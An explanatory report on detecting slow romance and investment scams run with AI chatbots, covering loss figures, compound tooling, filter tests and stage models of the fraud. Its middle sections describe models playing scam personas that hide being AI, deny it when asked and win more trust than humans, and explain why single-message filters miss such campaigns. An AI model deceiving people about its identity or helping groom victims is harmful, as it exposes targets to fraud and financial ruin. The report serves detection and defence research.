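# Detecting Slow Romance and Investment Scams Run Through AI Chatbots

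## Slow scams, chatbots, and who sees what

Romance fraud means taking money from someone by pretending to be their romantic partner. The fraudster finds the person on a dating service or social network, writes to them every day for weeks or months, and eventually invents a crisis that only money will solve. Romance-baiting, often called "pig butchering", begins the same way, but after building a romantic or friendly bond, the scammer steers the person into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency, on a website that the scammers control. The site displays invented profits and often allows a small withdrawal early on, which encourages larger deposits. When the investor tries to withdraw real money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

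Both frauds depend on a campaign, which is a planned series of messages to one or more people that builds trust in order to exploit it later. The messages go out under a persona, an invented identity with a name, photographs and a life story. A scam worker, who conducts the conversations for a criminal organisation, often operates the persona. Many scam workers are captives of the organisation. A target is anyone the scammer courts, and a victim is a target who has lost money or come to other harm.

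Criminals now use AI chatbots to write, translate or conduct these conversations. Almost any single message in a campaign could come from a sincere friend, so the chance of stopping the fraud depends on who can see more than one message and how early they see them. A chatbot that manipulates its own user with no scammer behind it, such as a companion app that exploits loneliness to sell subscriptions, is a separate problem.

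### Reported losses

The newest full-year American figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI recorded 23,159 complaints of "confidence/romance" fraud in 2025, with losses of $929 million, up from 17,910 complaints and $672 million in 2024. People aged 60 and over lost $584 million of the 2025 total. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for 61,559 complaints and $7.2 billion in losses, the largest losses of any fraud in the report.

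Neither figure measures romance-baiting. IC3 assigns one crime type to each complaint, so if a scammer courts someone for two months and then leads them to a fake exchange, the complaint may count as romance or investment, but not both. The romance category also includes scams based on family or friendly relationships, such as calls from a supposed grandchild in trouble, and the investment category includes people who just answered an advertisement. Most romance-baiting losses presumably fall within the two categories' combined $8.2 billion, but the tables don't show what share of that total they make up.

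By its own count, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that romance-scam losses rose 22% in 2025 to $1.48 billion (FTC, 2026). (Its notice prints "million", evidently by mistake, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives that figure from FTC data for the first nine months alone.) The notice also gives a loss of $2,020 "per person". This is presumably a median, since the nine-month total averages nearly $21,000 for each of 55,604 complaints. A minority of very large losses evidently makes up much of the total.

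Adding the FBI and FTC totals together could count some losses twice, because the FTC database pools reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). Both totals also leave out most of the harm. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) cites earlier research in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

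Official figures are a poor guide to the part AI plays. In the FBI data, 626 romance complaints (under 3%) mention AI, with losses of $19 million, and 4,356 investment complaints do, with losses of $632 million. The label "AI related" means only that the complaint refers to AI. Victims who never suspected a chatbot had no reason to mention one, and the FBI thinks many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The figures therefore reflect what victims suspected, and actual use could be much greater.

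### Two uses of a chatbot

A chatbot can help a scam worker or run the persona by itself. In the assisting role, it drafts, polishes or translates replies, while the worker reads the target's messages, decides what to do and sends the reply. In the autonomous role, software receives and answers the target's messages with no person in between.

When a scam worker uses a chatbot as an assistant, the model provider (the company that runs the AI model and gives others access to it) sees only scattered requests to translate a sentence or make a paragraph warmer. Many honest users ask for the same things. An autonomous persona, by contrast, needs standing instructions about its identity and goals, and both sides of the conversation have to pass through the model. Full automation would make the fraud cheaper to expand, but it would also give the provider far more evidence.

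*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, gives the most detailed account of current practice. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds, the guarded sites in Southeast Asia where much of this work takes place. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scam workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 held other positions, including team leader, money launderer and AI specialist. The researchers also reconstructed who did what in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. They drew on insiders' accounts, including floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched, and on staffing data that the compound's personnel staff confirmed.

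In that division, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built trust with them. The remaining 13% managed the operation, laundered its money, ran its technology and took the targets' savings. Insiders across the whole sample said that once a target trusts the persona, the junior worker passes the conversation to a senior specialist, because a clumsy request for money could waste weeks of preparation. Most of the labour, and so most of the writing a chatbot might do, comes before anyone seriously tries to take the target's money.

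From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT daily, and 30 said they reached it through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. Management had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Workers used ChatGPT by copying and pasting text. They would enter a rough draft and ask for the style of an upper-class professional, have a message translated into Arabic or Portuguese, or paste in the target's latest messages and ask for a suitable reply. Some operations also used chatbots to vary the opening "wrong number" texts, kept shared libraries of successful prompts, and tested having one worker use a model to answer several targets at once.

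No insider described a chatbot that handled the trust-building stage, or the whole fraud, from beginning to end. They said the obstacle was price, because trafficked labour still cost less than access to a model. Gressel and colleagues think full automation of the conversational work is almost inevitable as model prices fall and police raids make large compounds harder to run, though they expect people to keep control of the final extraction. This is a reasonable forecast. The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so 34 out of 34 does not establish that every compound uses ChatGPT. The 87% describes a single division, although the paper's abstract applies it to scam labour in general.

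### Testing an autonomous persona

Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment on WhatsApp to test whether an AI agent could do the trust-building alone. The 22 people who completed it had agreed to take part in a study of how relationships form online. They believed that both of their chat partners were human, but one was a university staff member and the other was an AI agent. Participants wrote to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and both partners followed a week's agenda that the researchers had derived from scam playbooks and victims' chats. The conversations were text-only and stayed platonic.

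Each morning the agent's software assembled instructions from the persona's life story, the day's agenda, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has since been superseded, wrote the replies. The software then split the replies into short messages, added occasional typos and delayed them to mimic the time a person would take to type. If the participant went quiet, the agent judged whether the conversation had ended naturally or a light "check-in" would be welcome. The instructions also told the agent not to reveal that it was an AI, and it complied.

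At the end, participants filled in three standard questionnaires on trust and connection for each partner. The average score was higher for the AI (p = 0.007, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about seven times in a thousand if both partners inspired equal trust). Emotional trust was clearly higher for the AI. Ratings of reliability and of trust in an online setting were also higher, but those differences were not statistically significant. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, ten (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

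Some participants had doubts during the week. One asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to answer, and accepted its explanation that it was typing between work projects. After the researchers disclosed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. The result also suggests that the clues were there and that people explained them away when nothing prompted them to look.

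It is uncertain how far these results apply to real fraud. The participants came from one author's university community and its networks, and 10 of the 32 who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the authors describe as unrelated to the study. The human partners had six hours of training, while a real scam worker may have months of practice and a violent manager. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so part of the gap in compliance may reflect the apps. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than wiring one's savings to a stranger. Finally, participants had agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas real targets often ignore the first text.

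One of the biases may run in the other direction. According to the paper, the volunteers were probably more at ease with technology than the people syndicates usually pursue. The experiment shows that a 2025 model could keep up a friendly human persona for a week with people who had no particular reason to be suspicious, and that they liked the persona, though it does not show that AI outperforms professional scammers. A detector that looks for stilted or mechanical prose will miss such a persona, and the commercial content filters the team tried did no better with the friendly stages of the fraud.

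### Software made for the compounds

Scammers can buy specialised software that falls between copying text from ChatGPT and running a fully autonomous agent. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. C4ADS, a nonprofit that researches conflict and security, carried out the investigation with the Associated Press. The tools' makers are what the AI industry calls developers, meaning businesses that build an app on top of a provider's model.

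The first tool, KT Smart Translation, lets a worker log in to accounts on 14 social and messaging platforms. It translates conversations in more than 100 languages using four services, including ChatGPT. It also records the chats and can translate them into Chinese so that Chinese-speaking overseers can read what their workers write. A built-in role-play chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, stores the notes a worker gives it about a profession and suggests replies that fit the character. This could let someone with little schooling pass for an engineer or a fund manager.

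The second set, the 007TG suite, included a product called SCRM Champion that combined 15 platforms in a single dashboard. It used OpenAI's models to generate automatic replies and suggest follow-up messages, and it managed targets much as ordinary sales software manages customers. According to a 2024 advertisement for an engineer to build it, users should be able to check whether a colleague had already contacted a target. The product's marketing also promised automatic transfers of targets between users. Another product in the suite, CloudSeven, monitored the workers. Its code could use models from more than 20 sources, which makes it easy to switch when one provider cuts off access.

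Di Girolamo argues that the developers may have designed these products with scammers in mind, although both sellers presented them as aids for Chinese businesses expanding abroad. The evidence is stronger on what the tools could do than on how people used them. Investigators could read application code from KT and CloudSeven, but SCRM Champion's code was encrypted, and many descriptions of features come from the sellers' own advertising. Neither the code nor the advertising shows how often workers let the software answer targets on its own. 007TG announced in December 2025 that it was closing, and blamed hackers. Web pages that had promoted it then led visitors to a similar tool, and Chinese authorities seized that tool's site late in 2025.

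### Who sees what

A single campaign therefore passes through several companies, each of which sees only part of it. The table lists what each could in principle observe. A platform here is any service where scammer and target meet or write to each other.

| Observer | What it sees | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to polish, translate or draft; with an autonomous persona, also its instructions and both sides of the chat | From first contact through trust-building | Which drafts the worker actually sends; often the extraction, which senior staff conduct |
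| App developer | Potentially the scammer's accounts on many platforms, the chat logs, the notes on targets and the handovers | From first contact to handover, and later if senior staff use the same tool | Payments made elsewhere |
| Messaging platform | Account details, contact patterns and users' reports; message text only where encryption does not hide it | From the first message on that service until the pair move elsewhere | Conversations on other services; the fake investment site |
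| Bank | The customer's payments, their size and the receiving account | When money moves | The relationship behind the payment; most of what happens after the money becomes cryptocurrency |
| Target | Every message, photograph and call, and the fake profits | Throughout | Who is really writing; the other targets who receive similar messages |

The developer may see more than any other company in the table, but when its customers are scam compounds, it also has the least reason to report what it sees. That leaves the provider, which has early but ambiguous evidence; the bank, which has more concrete evidence but gets it late; and the platforms, which fall in between. Scammers deliberately limit what any one platform can learn. Nearly 60% of people who reported losing money to a romance scam in 2025 told the FTC that it started on social media, but insiders told Gressel and colleagues that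 workers soon move promising targets to an encrypted messaging app, partly to escape the first platform's safeguards.

Targets see more of the scam than anyone else, but they often cannot interpret what they see. According to the FBI, 78% of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud contacted by its Operation Level Up in 2025 did not know they were being deceived. Even targets who suspect a scam may not end the relationship. The Associated Press' *She knew he wasn’t real. She was in love with him anyway* describes Jean Booth, who waited for a boyfriend she had never met or spoken to by phone, although part of her knew he would not come. He wrote that he was stranded and in danger, and asked her for money again.

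### Measuring a detector

Anyone who tries to detect such campaigns will miss some and flag some innocent people. Recall is the share of real fraud cases that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are fraud. All three depend on whether a case is a message, a conversation or an account. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases that are fraud.

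Suppose, with invented numbers, that a messaging service examines 100,000 conversations and that 100 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 frauds. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 innocent conversations, which is 999. The precision is then

90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

About eleven of every twelve flags are on innocent people, even though the detector classifies 99% of innocent conversations correctly. The service would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct at the same recall.

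It could also change which conversations it examines. If other evidence, such as links to known scam accounts, narrowed the search to 1,000 conversations that still contained all 100 frauds, the base rate would be 10%. The same detector would flag 90 frauds and 9 innocent conversations, a precision of 91%.

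## Why single messages look harmless

Gressel and colleagues describe the supportive talk that fills most of a romance-baiting scam as "benign in isolation". More exactly, a message is benign in isolation if a sincere writer is about as likely to send it as a scammer is, whatever the sender's motive. A scammer who asks how someone slept may be planning to rob them, but affectionate people ask the same thing, so the question alone is almost no evidence of a scam.

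### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much a message reveals. It is the probability of seeing the message if the conversation is fraudulent, divided by the probability of seeing it if the conversation is innocent:

likelihood ratio = P(message, if fraud) ÷ P(message, if not fraud).

If one conversation in 1,000 is fraudulent, the odds of fraud are 1 to 999 before anyone reads a message. Reading a message multiplies those odds by its ratio, which is how much more often such a message appears in fraudulent conversations than in legitimate ones. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 1.5 raises the probability of fraud from 0.1% to 0.15%, which is still too low to act on. A flag from the hypothetical detector described earlier has a ratio of 90 (90% ÷ 1%), which is why only about 8% of its flags were correct. A single piece of evidence would need a ratio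 of 999 to raise the probability of fraud to 50%.

The ratio also limits how well any filter can work, because a filter's recall cannot exceed its false positive rate multiplied by the highest ratio among the messages it flags. Suppose a filter judges one early message from each conversation, and none of these messages has a ratio above 2. To catch 90% of the frauds, it would have to flag at least 45% of the innocent conversations. The same limit applies to a more capable model, which can estimate the ratio more accurately but cannot raise it.

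How suspicious a message looks depends on which innocent conversations it is compared with. Scammers probably send "I miss you" far more often than the average user of a messaging app, because most people there are writing to relatives and colleagues. But scammers send it about as often as people in new long-distance relationships do, so a filter tuned on all traffic could end up flagging genuine courtship.

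### Six messages

The messages below are invented. Helen met Mark on a dating app, and he says he is a furniture maker setting up a workshop in Portugal. The table gives six of the messages he sent her over six weeks.

| Message | Day | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | "I'm new to online dating and a bit nervous. Could we just write for a while before we meet?" |
| 2 | 10 | "Good morning! Did you sleep any better? I kept thinking about what you told me about your sister." |
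| 3 | 16 | "I hardly open this app now that I've met you. Shall we move to WhatsApp?" |
| 4 | 25 | "Long day. Nearly all my money is in the workshop until the spring orders come in, but talking to you helps." |
| 5 | 34 | "I looked at flights for June. I want to see your garden and finally cook you dinner." |
| 6 | 41 | "The supplier wants another £4,000 before he'll release the machines, and you know I have nothing free until spring. Could you lend it to me?" |

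A sincere Mark, who really was new to online dating and had put his savings into a workshop, could send Helen the same first five messages word for word. A filter that receives only the text of one message has to return the same result for both men, whatever model it runs on.

Some of the five may have a ratio slightly above 1. If 95% of scammers and 60% of sincere daters suggest moving to another app (again, invented figures), message 3 has a ratio of about 1.6. Sincere partners do ask for loans, but seldom after six weeks and before a first meeting, as in message 6. If 80% of scammers and 1% of sincere partners send a similar message, the ratio is 80.

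In a romance-baiting version, message 4 would mention a good week of trading, and message 6 would offer to show Helen how it works.

### The argument against judging messages one at a time

The argument has three premises:

1. The deception concerns facts outside the text, namely who is writing and what they intend.
2. Scammers build trust with the same words that people use to make friends.
3. The request for money may come late, from another person or on another service.

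A filter that judges each message alone cannot distinguish fraud from friendship early in a campaign. Several weak signals might add up to a strong one, but a filter that doesn't retain earlier messages cannot combine them.

Some messages can't be judged from their text alone. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 real samples from Reddit, image searches and paid volunteers' screenshots, and labelled each one "Scam", "Clean" or "Uncertain". They labelled 802 samples (29%) "Uncertain" because even experts could not decide without outside information, such as the sender's address. A security company repeated the work on 59,991 of its own samples and found that 33% were uncertain.

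These collections cover many kinds of scam, and a platform can detect some of them by checking outside information, such as by comparing a link with a list of known scam sites. But it can't look up whether Mark means what he writes. The text can reveal some lies about identity, such as when a hometown changes between week one and week four, but noticing a contradiction takes at least two messages.

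The best evidence here comes from forensic linguist Elisabeth Carter's *The Language of Romance Crimes* (2024), which analyses 71 extracts of real correspondence from 30 cases of romance fraud. One fraudster, "James", told his target that he was new to internet dating and preferred to keep to email until they met. Carter calls this a set-up. The statement draws no scrutiny at the time, but the fraudster can rely on it later, such as when the target asks why they still haven't met.

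Carter's *Inside Romance Frauds* gives a fuller example, in which a fraudster, "Avery", posed as a boxing promoter. He told his target, "Mandy", that venues were expensive, that a single fight could take a year to arrange, and that good business people spend money before they make any. Nine days later he asked her for £6,000 to clear goods at a port, and reminded her that he had already mentioned the goods. Mandy eventually lost £60,000. The pair exchanged more than 14,000 messages over six months, so anyone checking them one by one would have had to read a lot of ordinary conversation to find the few that mattered.

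Fraudsters have a strong reason to make each message look harmless: if they alarm a target in the first week, they lose the target. Carter (2021) argues in *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit* that they have to balance romance against finance to keep their intent hidden. Even a message with a purely practical purpose can pass as devotion. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers asked targets to delete their dating apps as proof that the relationship was serious. The real reason was that the workers' own accounts on those apps would soon change.

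Researchers who work with large collections of scams run into the same ambiguity. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 11,573 scam conversations from reports to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, to test whether models could predict a scammer's next move. They started the predictions only once a classifier was at least 90% confident that the conversation so far looked like a scam. They chose this over a fixed early turn because the first contact and sometimes the first exchange after it "may still appear ambiguous".

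None of this work measures a likelihood ratio. Carter chose extracts to show how a fraud unfolds and did not compare them with letters between sincere couples, and *PreScam* contains only scams. Some of the wording in real scams also seems less ordinary than Mark's. "James" introduced himself as a "caring, honest and God fearing man", a phrase that may well be more common among fraudsters than among sincere daters. But a chatbot can easily remove stock phrases like this, and the workers described earlier already use ChatGPT to rewrite their drafts.

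In the compounds, a senior colleague usually makes the serious requests late in the conversation, which may have changed services more than once by then. One survivor described moving targets from WeChat, which has strict rules, to QQ, another Chinese messaging service, and then to encrypted international apps. After such a move, a filter on the first service would not receive message 6.

This premise is weaker for ordinary romance fraud. Avery asked for the money himself, in the same WhatsApp chat where he had talked about boxing. In such a case, any filter that can read the chat can check the request, which has a high ratio. But by then Helen has had six weeks to become attached, and Mark's story has prepared her for the request. The premise therefore supports the claim that message-level filters act late, but not that they never get a chance to act.

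### Testing commercial filters

Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that companies offer to app developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. Their ethics rules barred them from sending real victims' chats to outside services, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each dialogue covers seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and ends before the scammer extracts money. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism. For comparison, the team generated 250 tax scams, 250 e-commerce scams and 250 ordinary chats.

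Each filter judged every turn separately. If any turn triggered it, the whole dialogue counted as flagged.

| Share of dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers then looked at what had triggered the flags. In the romance-baiting dialogues, every flag from every filter was wrong, because the message that set it off was innocuous. OpenAI's filter, for example, classed a fond remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. This is why the paper's abstract gives the detection rate as 0.0%. (The paper reports the share of flags that were wrong under the label "FPR", which is not the false positive rate defined earlier.)

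OpenAI's filter still flagged 47 romance-baiting dialogues and only one ordinary chat, but this difference may not make it a useful scam detector. If affectionate teasing caused most of the flags, sincere couples would trigger them too. The ordinary chats weren't sampled from courtships, so the comparison doesn't test this. Length may also have contributed, since a week-long dialogue gives the filter more than 200 chances to flag a harmless message.

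OpenAI and Google designed their filters mainly to catch toxic and harmful speech, and neither filter flagged a single tax or e-commerce scam. Their failure on romance-baiting is therefore weak evidence about romance-baiting in particular. Llama Guard's results are more informative, because it detected most of the explicit frauds but none of the slow ones.

The dialogues are a more serious weakness. GPT-4.1 wrote them from a scam playbook, with instructions to introduce signs of wealth sparingly, and the team left out the stage at which money changes hands. The filters therefore found nothing partly because the dialogues contained nothing for them to find. The dialogues represent the trust-building stage fairly if the playbook is typical, but the test cannot establish that it is. The team also did not ask a capable general-purpose model to judge the messages, which a company building a filter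 today would probably try first.

### Newer tests

Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) answer some of these objections in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*. They built a single-message detector specifically for fraud, using the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1. It caught all 287 phishing texts in one test. They also tested it on 83 real conversations between romance fraudsters and a researcher, cut off before the point where a fraud would succeed. Working alone, the detector caught 7.1% of these, or about six, at turn 313 on average.

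A detector built for fraud, running on a capable model and given real chats, also missed nearly everything. However, the system passes a message to this detector only when the message contains a link, phone number or email address. The result shows that these details are a poor guide to romance fraud, but it doesn't show how well the same model would do if it checked every message.

Adnan and colleagues also report that a second detector, which kept a running summary of each conversation, flagged all 83 frauds, half of them by the sixth turn. This counts against the argument, because the early messages in a scam may differ from friendly ones more than the second premise allows. Alternatively, the detector may have learned to flag any stranger who starts a courtship online. The team's innocent conversations included no sincere online romances, so their figures cannot show which explanation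 is right.

Another study suggests that commercial filters fail partly because nobody trained them for this kind of harm. In *HRGuard*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) examined what people ask of an AI assistant, which is closer to what a model provider sees. They wrote 1,000 five-turn dialogues. In half, the user wants help manipulating someone, and the requests grow more explicit. In the other half, a possible victim asks for advice. With no filter, the model DeepSeek-v4-pro gave harmful help in 44% of all dialogues. Filters that classified single turns reduced this to 42% (Google's ShieldGemma), 40% (Alibaba's Qwen3Guard) and 30% (Llama Guard).

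These requests were not benign even in isolation, yet the filters let most of the harmful help through. Gressel and colleagues' result may therefore have occurred both because the messages looked innocent and because the filters had no suitable category for manipulation. Better training could fix only the missing category.

Without context, a message about money can suggest fraud but not show how far the fraud has progressed. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 152 short texts from Reddit, mostly victims' accounts of what had happened, and asked which stage of a romance fraud each belonged to. The model correctly classified 8 of the 28 texts about the first request for money. It assigned the other 20 to a later stage, in which the scammer asks for more money. One of these was a victim's remark that the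 scammer's phone had broken in the shower and she wanted a replacement. The model did associate these texts with fraud, so the low score is not evidence that requests for money look harmless.

None of these studies tested a late-2026 frontier model on a mix of single messages from real frauds and from sincere couples. That experiment would estimate the likelihood ratio directly. A strong model might detect patterns that human readers miss, such as a phrase from a popular scam playbook, which would push some ratios above 1. It would find no such patterns in messages that scammers and sincere partners send word for word.

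### Asking the persona directly

A suspicious target can ask whether they are talking to a machine. Gressel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would admit it. They gave each model the WhatsApp persona's instructions, which told it to hide that it was an AI, and then posed five challenges, 20 times each in separate sessions. Some were simple questions ("Are you a bot?"), and one told the model that using AI to deceive people was unethical and that it should admit what it was. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

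A chatbot with these instructions is thus about as likely as a person to deny being an AI, so the denial has a likelihood ratio near 1. Even an honest answer would not show whether the sender is committing fraud, since a human scam worker can truthfully say that he is human.

Models may also fail to disclose that they are AI without such a blunt instruction. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 open-weight models with questions about their knowledge and expertise. Under neutral instructions, they acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers, but when given a professional role, the average fell to 36%. On the first question, models disclosed in 35% of cases when playing a financial adviser and 4% when playing a neurosurgeon. In a further test, adding a sentence that told the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised disclosure from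 23% to 67%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26%. A scammer who writes the persona's instructions will leave that sentence out, so any such safeguard would have to come from the model provider.

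## Stage models of romance and investment fraud

A detector that stores earlier messages can search them for a pattern, but it needs at least a rough description of that pattern. Most published accounts are stage models, which describe a fraud as an ordered series of phases, each with its own aim and tactics. In the simplest version, the scammer makes contact to find someone responsive, builds trust so that a request for money will succeed, and then makes the request.

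Stage models divide a scam into phases that usually come in the same order, with the scammer's aim changing from one to the next. The phases have no fixed length, and trust-building may last two weeks or a year. Knowing the current phase also isn't enough to predict what the scammer will do next. After a target refuses to send money, the scammer may ask for a smaller amount, send an angry message or spend another month being affectionate.

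### Whitty's model

*What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, a systematic review by Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues of research from 2000 to 2021, identifies the "scammers persuasive techniques model" as the field's dominant framework. Whitty built the model in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (2013) from interviews with 20 people, all but one of them in the UK. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000, and the other four had fallen for a fake relationship but never paid. Whitty recruited some through the Serious Organised Crime Agency, then a British police body, and others from volunteers who had taken part in an earlier survey. Most interviews lasted three to five hours. Whitty looked for recurring themes and divided the fraud into seven stages.

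The sequence begins with a target who is motivated to find an ideal partner, before there is any contact for a detector to observe. Every participant fitted this description, but nearly everyone on a dating site does too, and Whitty did not interview daters who had not been deceived by a scammer.

The target then comes across an ideal profile. Male personas were often widowed fathers with a profession, a business or a high military rank. Female personas were usually young and poor, and their profiles used stolen photographs of models.

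In the third stage, grooming, the scammer gains the target's trust. The persona lives or works abroad, which explains why the couple can't meet and gives the scammer time. Participants described receiving emailed poems, and instant messages every morning and evening until the conversation became part of their daily routine. They confided things they had never told anyone. Towards the end of this stage, the scammer may ask for a gift to see whether the target will comply.

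In the sting, the scammer asks for money. Most scammers in the sample began with a small request and then asked for more, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. Others skipped the small request and claimed to be in a crisis. One woman, "Fiona", had been talking to a scammer's persona for about a month when he sent a plea for help. He had never asked her for anything before, but he had learned how much money she had while planning a life with her in France. She paid more than £90,000 in a weekend.

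If the target refuses, the scammer may return to grooming and try again later. One man left a scam after two weeks, when a persona on a "business trip" to Nigeria asked him for money. The interview revealed that a second scammer was also deceiving him. He believed that relationship was real because the persona, supposedly Romanian, had waited more than a year before mentioning money. Whitty takes this as a sign that skilful grooming can overcome a person's knowledge of scams, though it is only one case.

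In the fifth stage, continuation, the scammer invents new crises or makes more small requests. A scammer who meets resistance may ask for less. "Fred" told a woman that he couldn't afford her £2,000 airfare, and she said she could find half of it herself. Whitty also describes near wins, in which the couple almost meet. For example, the target buys the plane ticket, but the scammer then claims that the persona has had an accident on the way to the airport and needs money for the hospital. This stage ends when the target runs out of money, walks away or learns the truth, most often from the police.

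Not every victim goes through the last two stages. In a few cases, once the money was gone, the scammer persuaded the victim to perform sexual acts on a webcam. Re-victimisation was more common. Someone claiming to be a police officer in West Africa would offer to return the stolen money for a couple of thousand pounds, or the scammer would confess to the fraud but claim to have fallen in love with the victim.

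Two years later, Whitty's (2015) *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* reused the interviews and added 200 posts from a public support forum and a two-hour interview with a SOCA officer. Its model has five stages: profile, grooming, sting, sexual abuse and revelation. Whitty removed the motivated target stage, made continuation part of the sting, and described re-victimisation as a "second wave" after the revelation. Whitty divided largely the same cases into seven stages and then five, so the number of stages is a choice about how to describe the fraud, and a detector shouldn't depend on it.

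### Other ways to divide the fraud

Gressel and colleagues divide romance-baiting into three stages called the hook, the line and the sinker. During the hook, workers send messages in bulk and screen whoever answers. A trafficking survivor told the researchers that workers had to collect "key information" in the first few conversations, including the person's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The scam team then decided whether to continue. Workers drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts. They build trust during the line, and the sinker is the fake investment.

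OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes every kind of scam the company has found among its users in three stages: ping (cold contact), zing (stirring strong emotion) and sting (taking the money). The ping and zing may come in the same message, as when a stranger's first text promises high pay for little work.

Sun and colleagues give the only formal definition. Their "scam kill chain", a term adapted from computer security, treats a conversation as three consecutive blocks:

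conversation = initial contact ⊕ engagement ⊕ termination,

where ⊕ means "followed by". Each message belongs to exactly one phase, and no phase can recur. Termination is the point at which the scammer tries to collect, for example by asking for payment. This makes the phases easy to compute with, but it leaves no place for Whitty's scammers, who went back to grooming after a failed sting. The 11,573 conversations in the dataset can't show that scams naturally have three phases either, because the researchers instructed a language model to sort every report into those three.

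Victims' accounts provide more detail. Acharya and Holz (2024), in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, analysed 2,570 narratives from two public databases of cryptocurrency abuse. They sorted them with keywords and a language model, and checked 30–50% of the model's work by hand. Of these narratives, 1,280 described emotional manipulation:

- overwhelming declarations of love (340)
- making the victim feel guilty for not trusting the scammer (290)
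- urgency and pressure (260)
- discouraging the victim from telling others (210)
- promises of a shared future (180)

These counts are best read as minimums, since a victim may have kept the secret without mentioning it. They also don't show the order in which the tactics were used, because the tactics are undated.

For *Hello, is this Anna?*, Oak and Shafiq (2025) interviewed 26 victims of romance-baiting and divided the fraud into seven stages: lure, bond, bait, feed, squeeze, cut and encore. The table matches the stages of the six models as closely as their definitions allow.

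| Scheme | Contact | Building trust | Taking money | Afterwards | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitty (2013) | Ideal profile | Grooming | Sting, continuation | Sexual abuse (a few cases), re-victimisation | 20 interviews with people deceived |
| Gressel and colleagues | Hook | Line | Sinker | – | 145 insiders and 5 victims |
| OpenAI | Ping | Zing | Sting | – | Accounts the company banned |
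| Sun and colleagues | Initial contact | Engagement | Termination | – | 11,573 reported conversations |
| Acharya and Holz | Initial contact | Relationship-building, emotional manipulation | Techniques for stealing funds | Financial and psychological impact | 2,570 victim narratives |
| Oak and Shafiq | Lure | Bond | Bait, feed, squeeze, cut | Encore | 26 interviews with victims |

In all six models, the scammer makes contact, builds trust, and then seeks money. The models differ mainly in how finely they divide the money stage, and those from studies of victims divide it most finely.

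Estimates of timing vary much more. In Oak and Shafiq's interviews, the bond lasted between 3 and 11 months. Acharya and Holz also surveyed 584 Americans, 20 of whom reported falling for such a scam. Seven of the 20 said the trust-building took one or two weeks, and five said it took more than three months. A detector that required three months of chat before flagging a scam would have missed most of these cases.

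### Where investment fraud departs from romance fraud

Victims of romance fraud know they are giving or lending money to someone and see nothing come back, while victims of romance-baiting believe the money is still theirs. This changes what the scammer has to say in the later stages.

The victim's first investments are small and appear to make money. Oak and Shafiq's interviewees first invested $20 to $125. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that victims can often withdraw some of their early winnings, but only three of Oak and Shafiq's 26 interviewees had done so. A rising balance on the screen may often be enough to persuade victims. To a bank or a cautious relative, a successful withdrawal looks like evidence against fraud.

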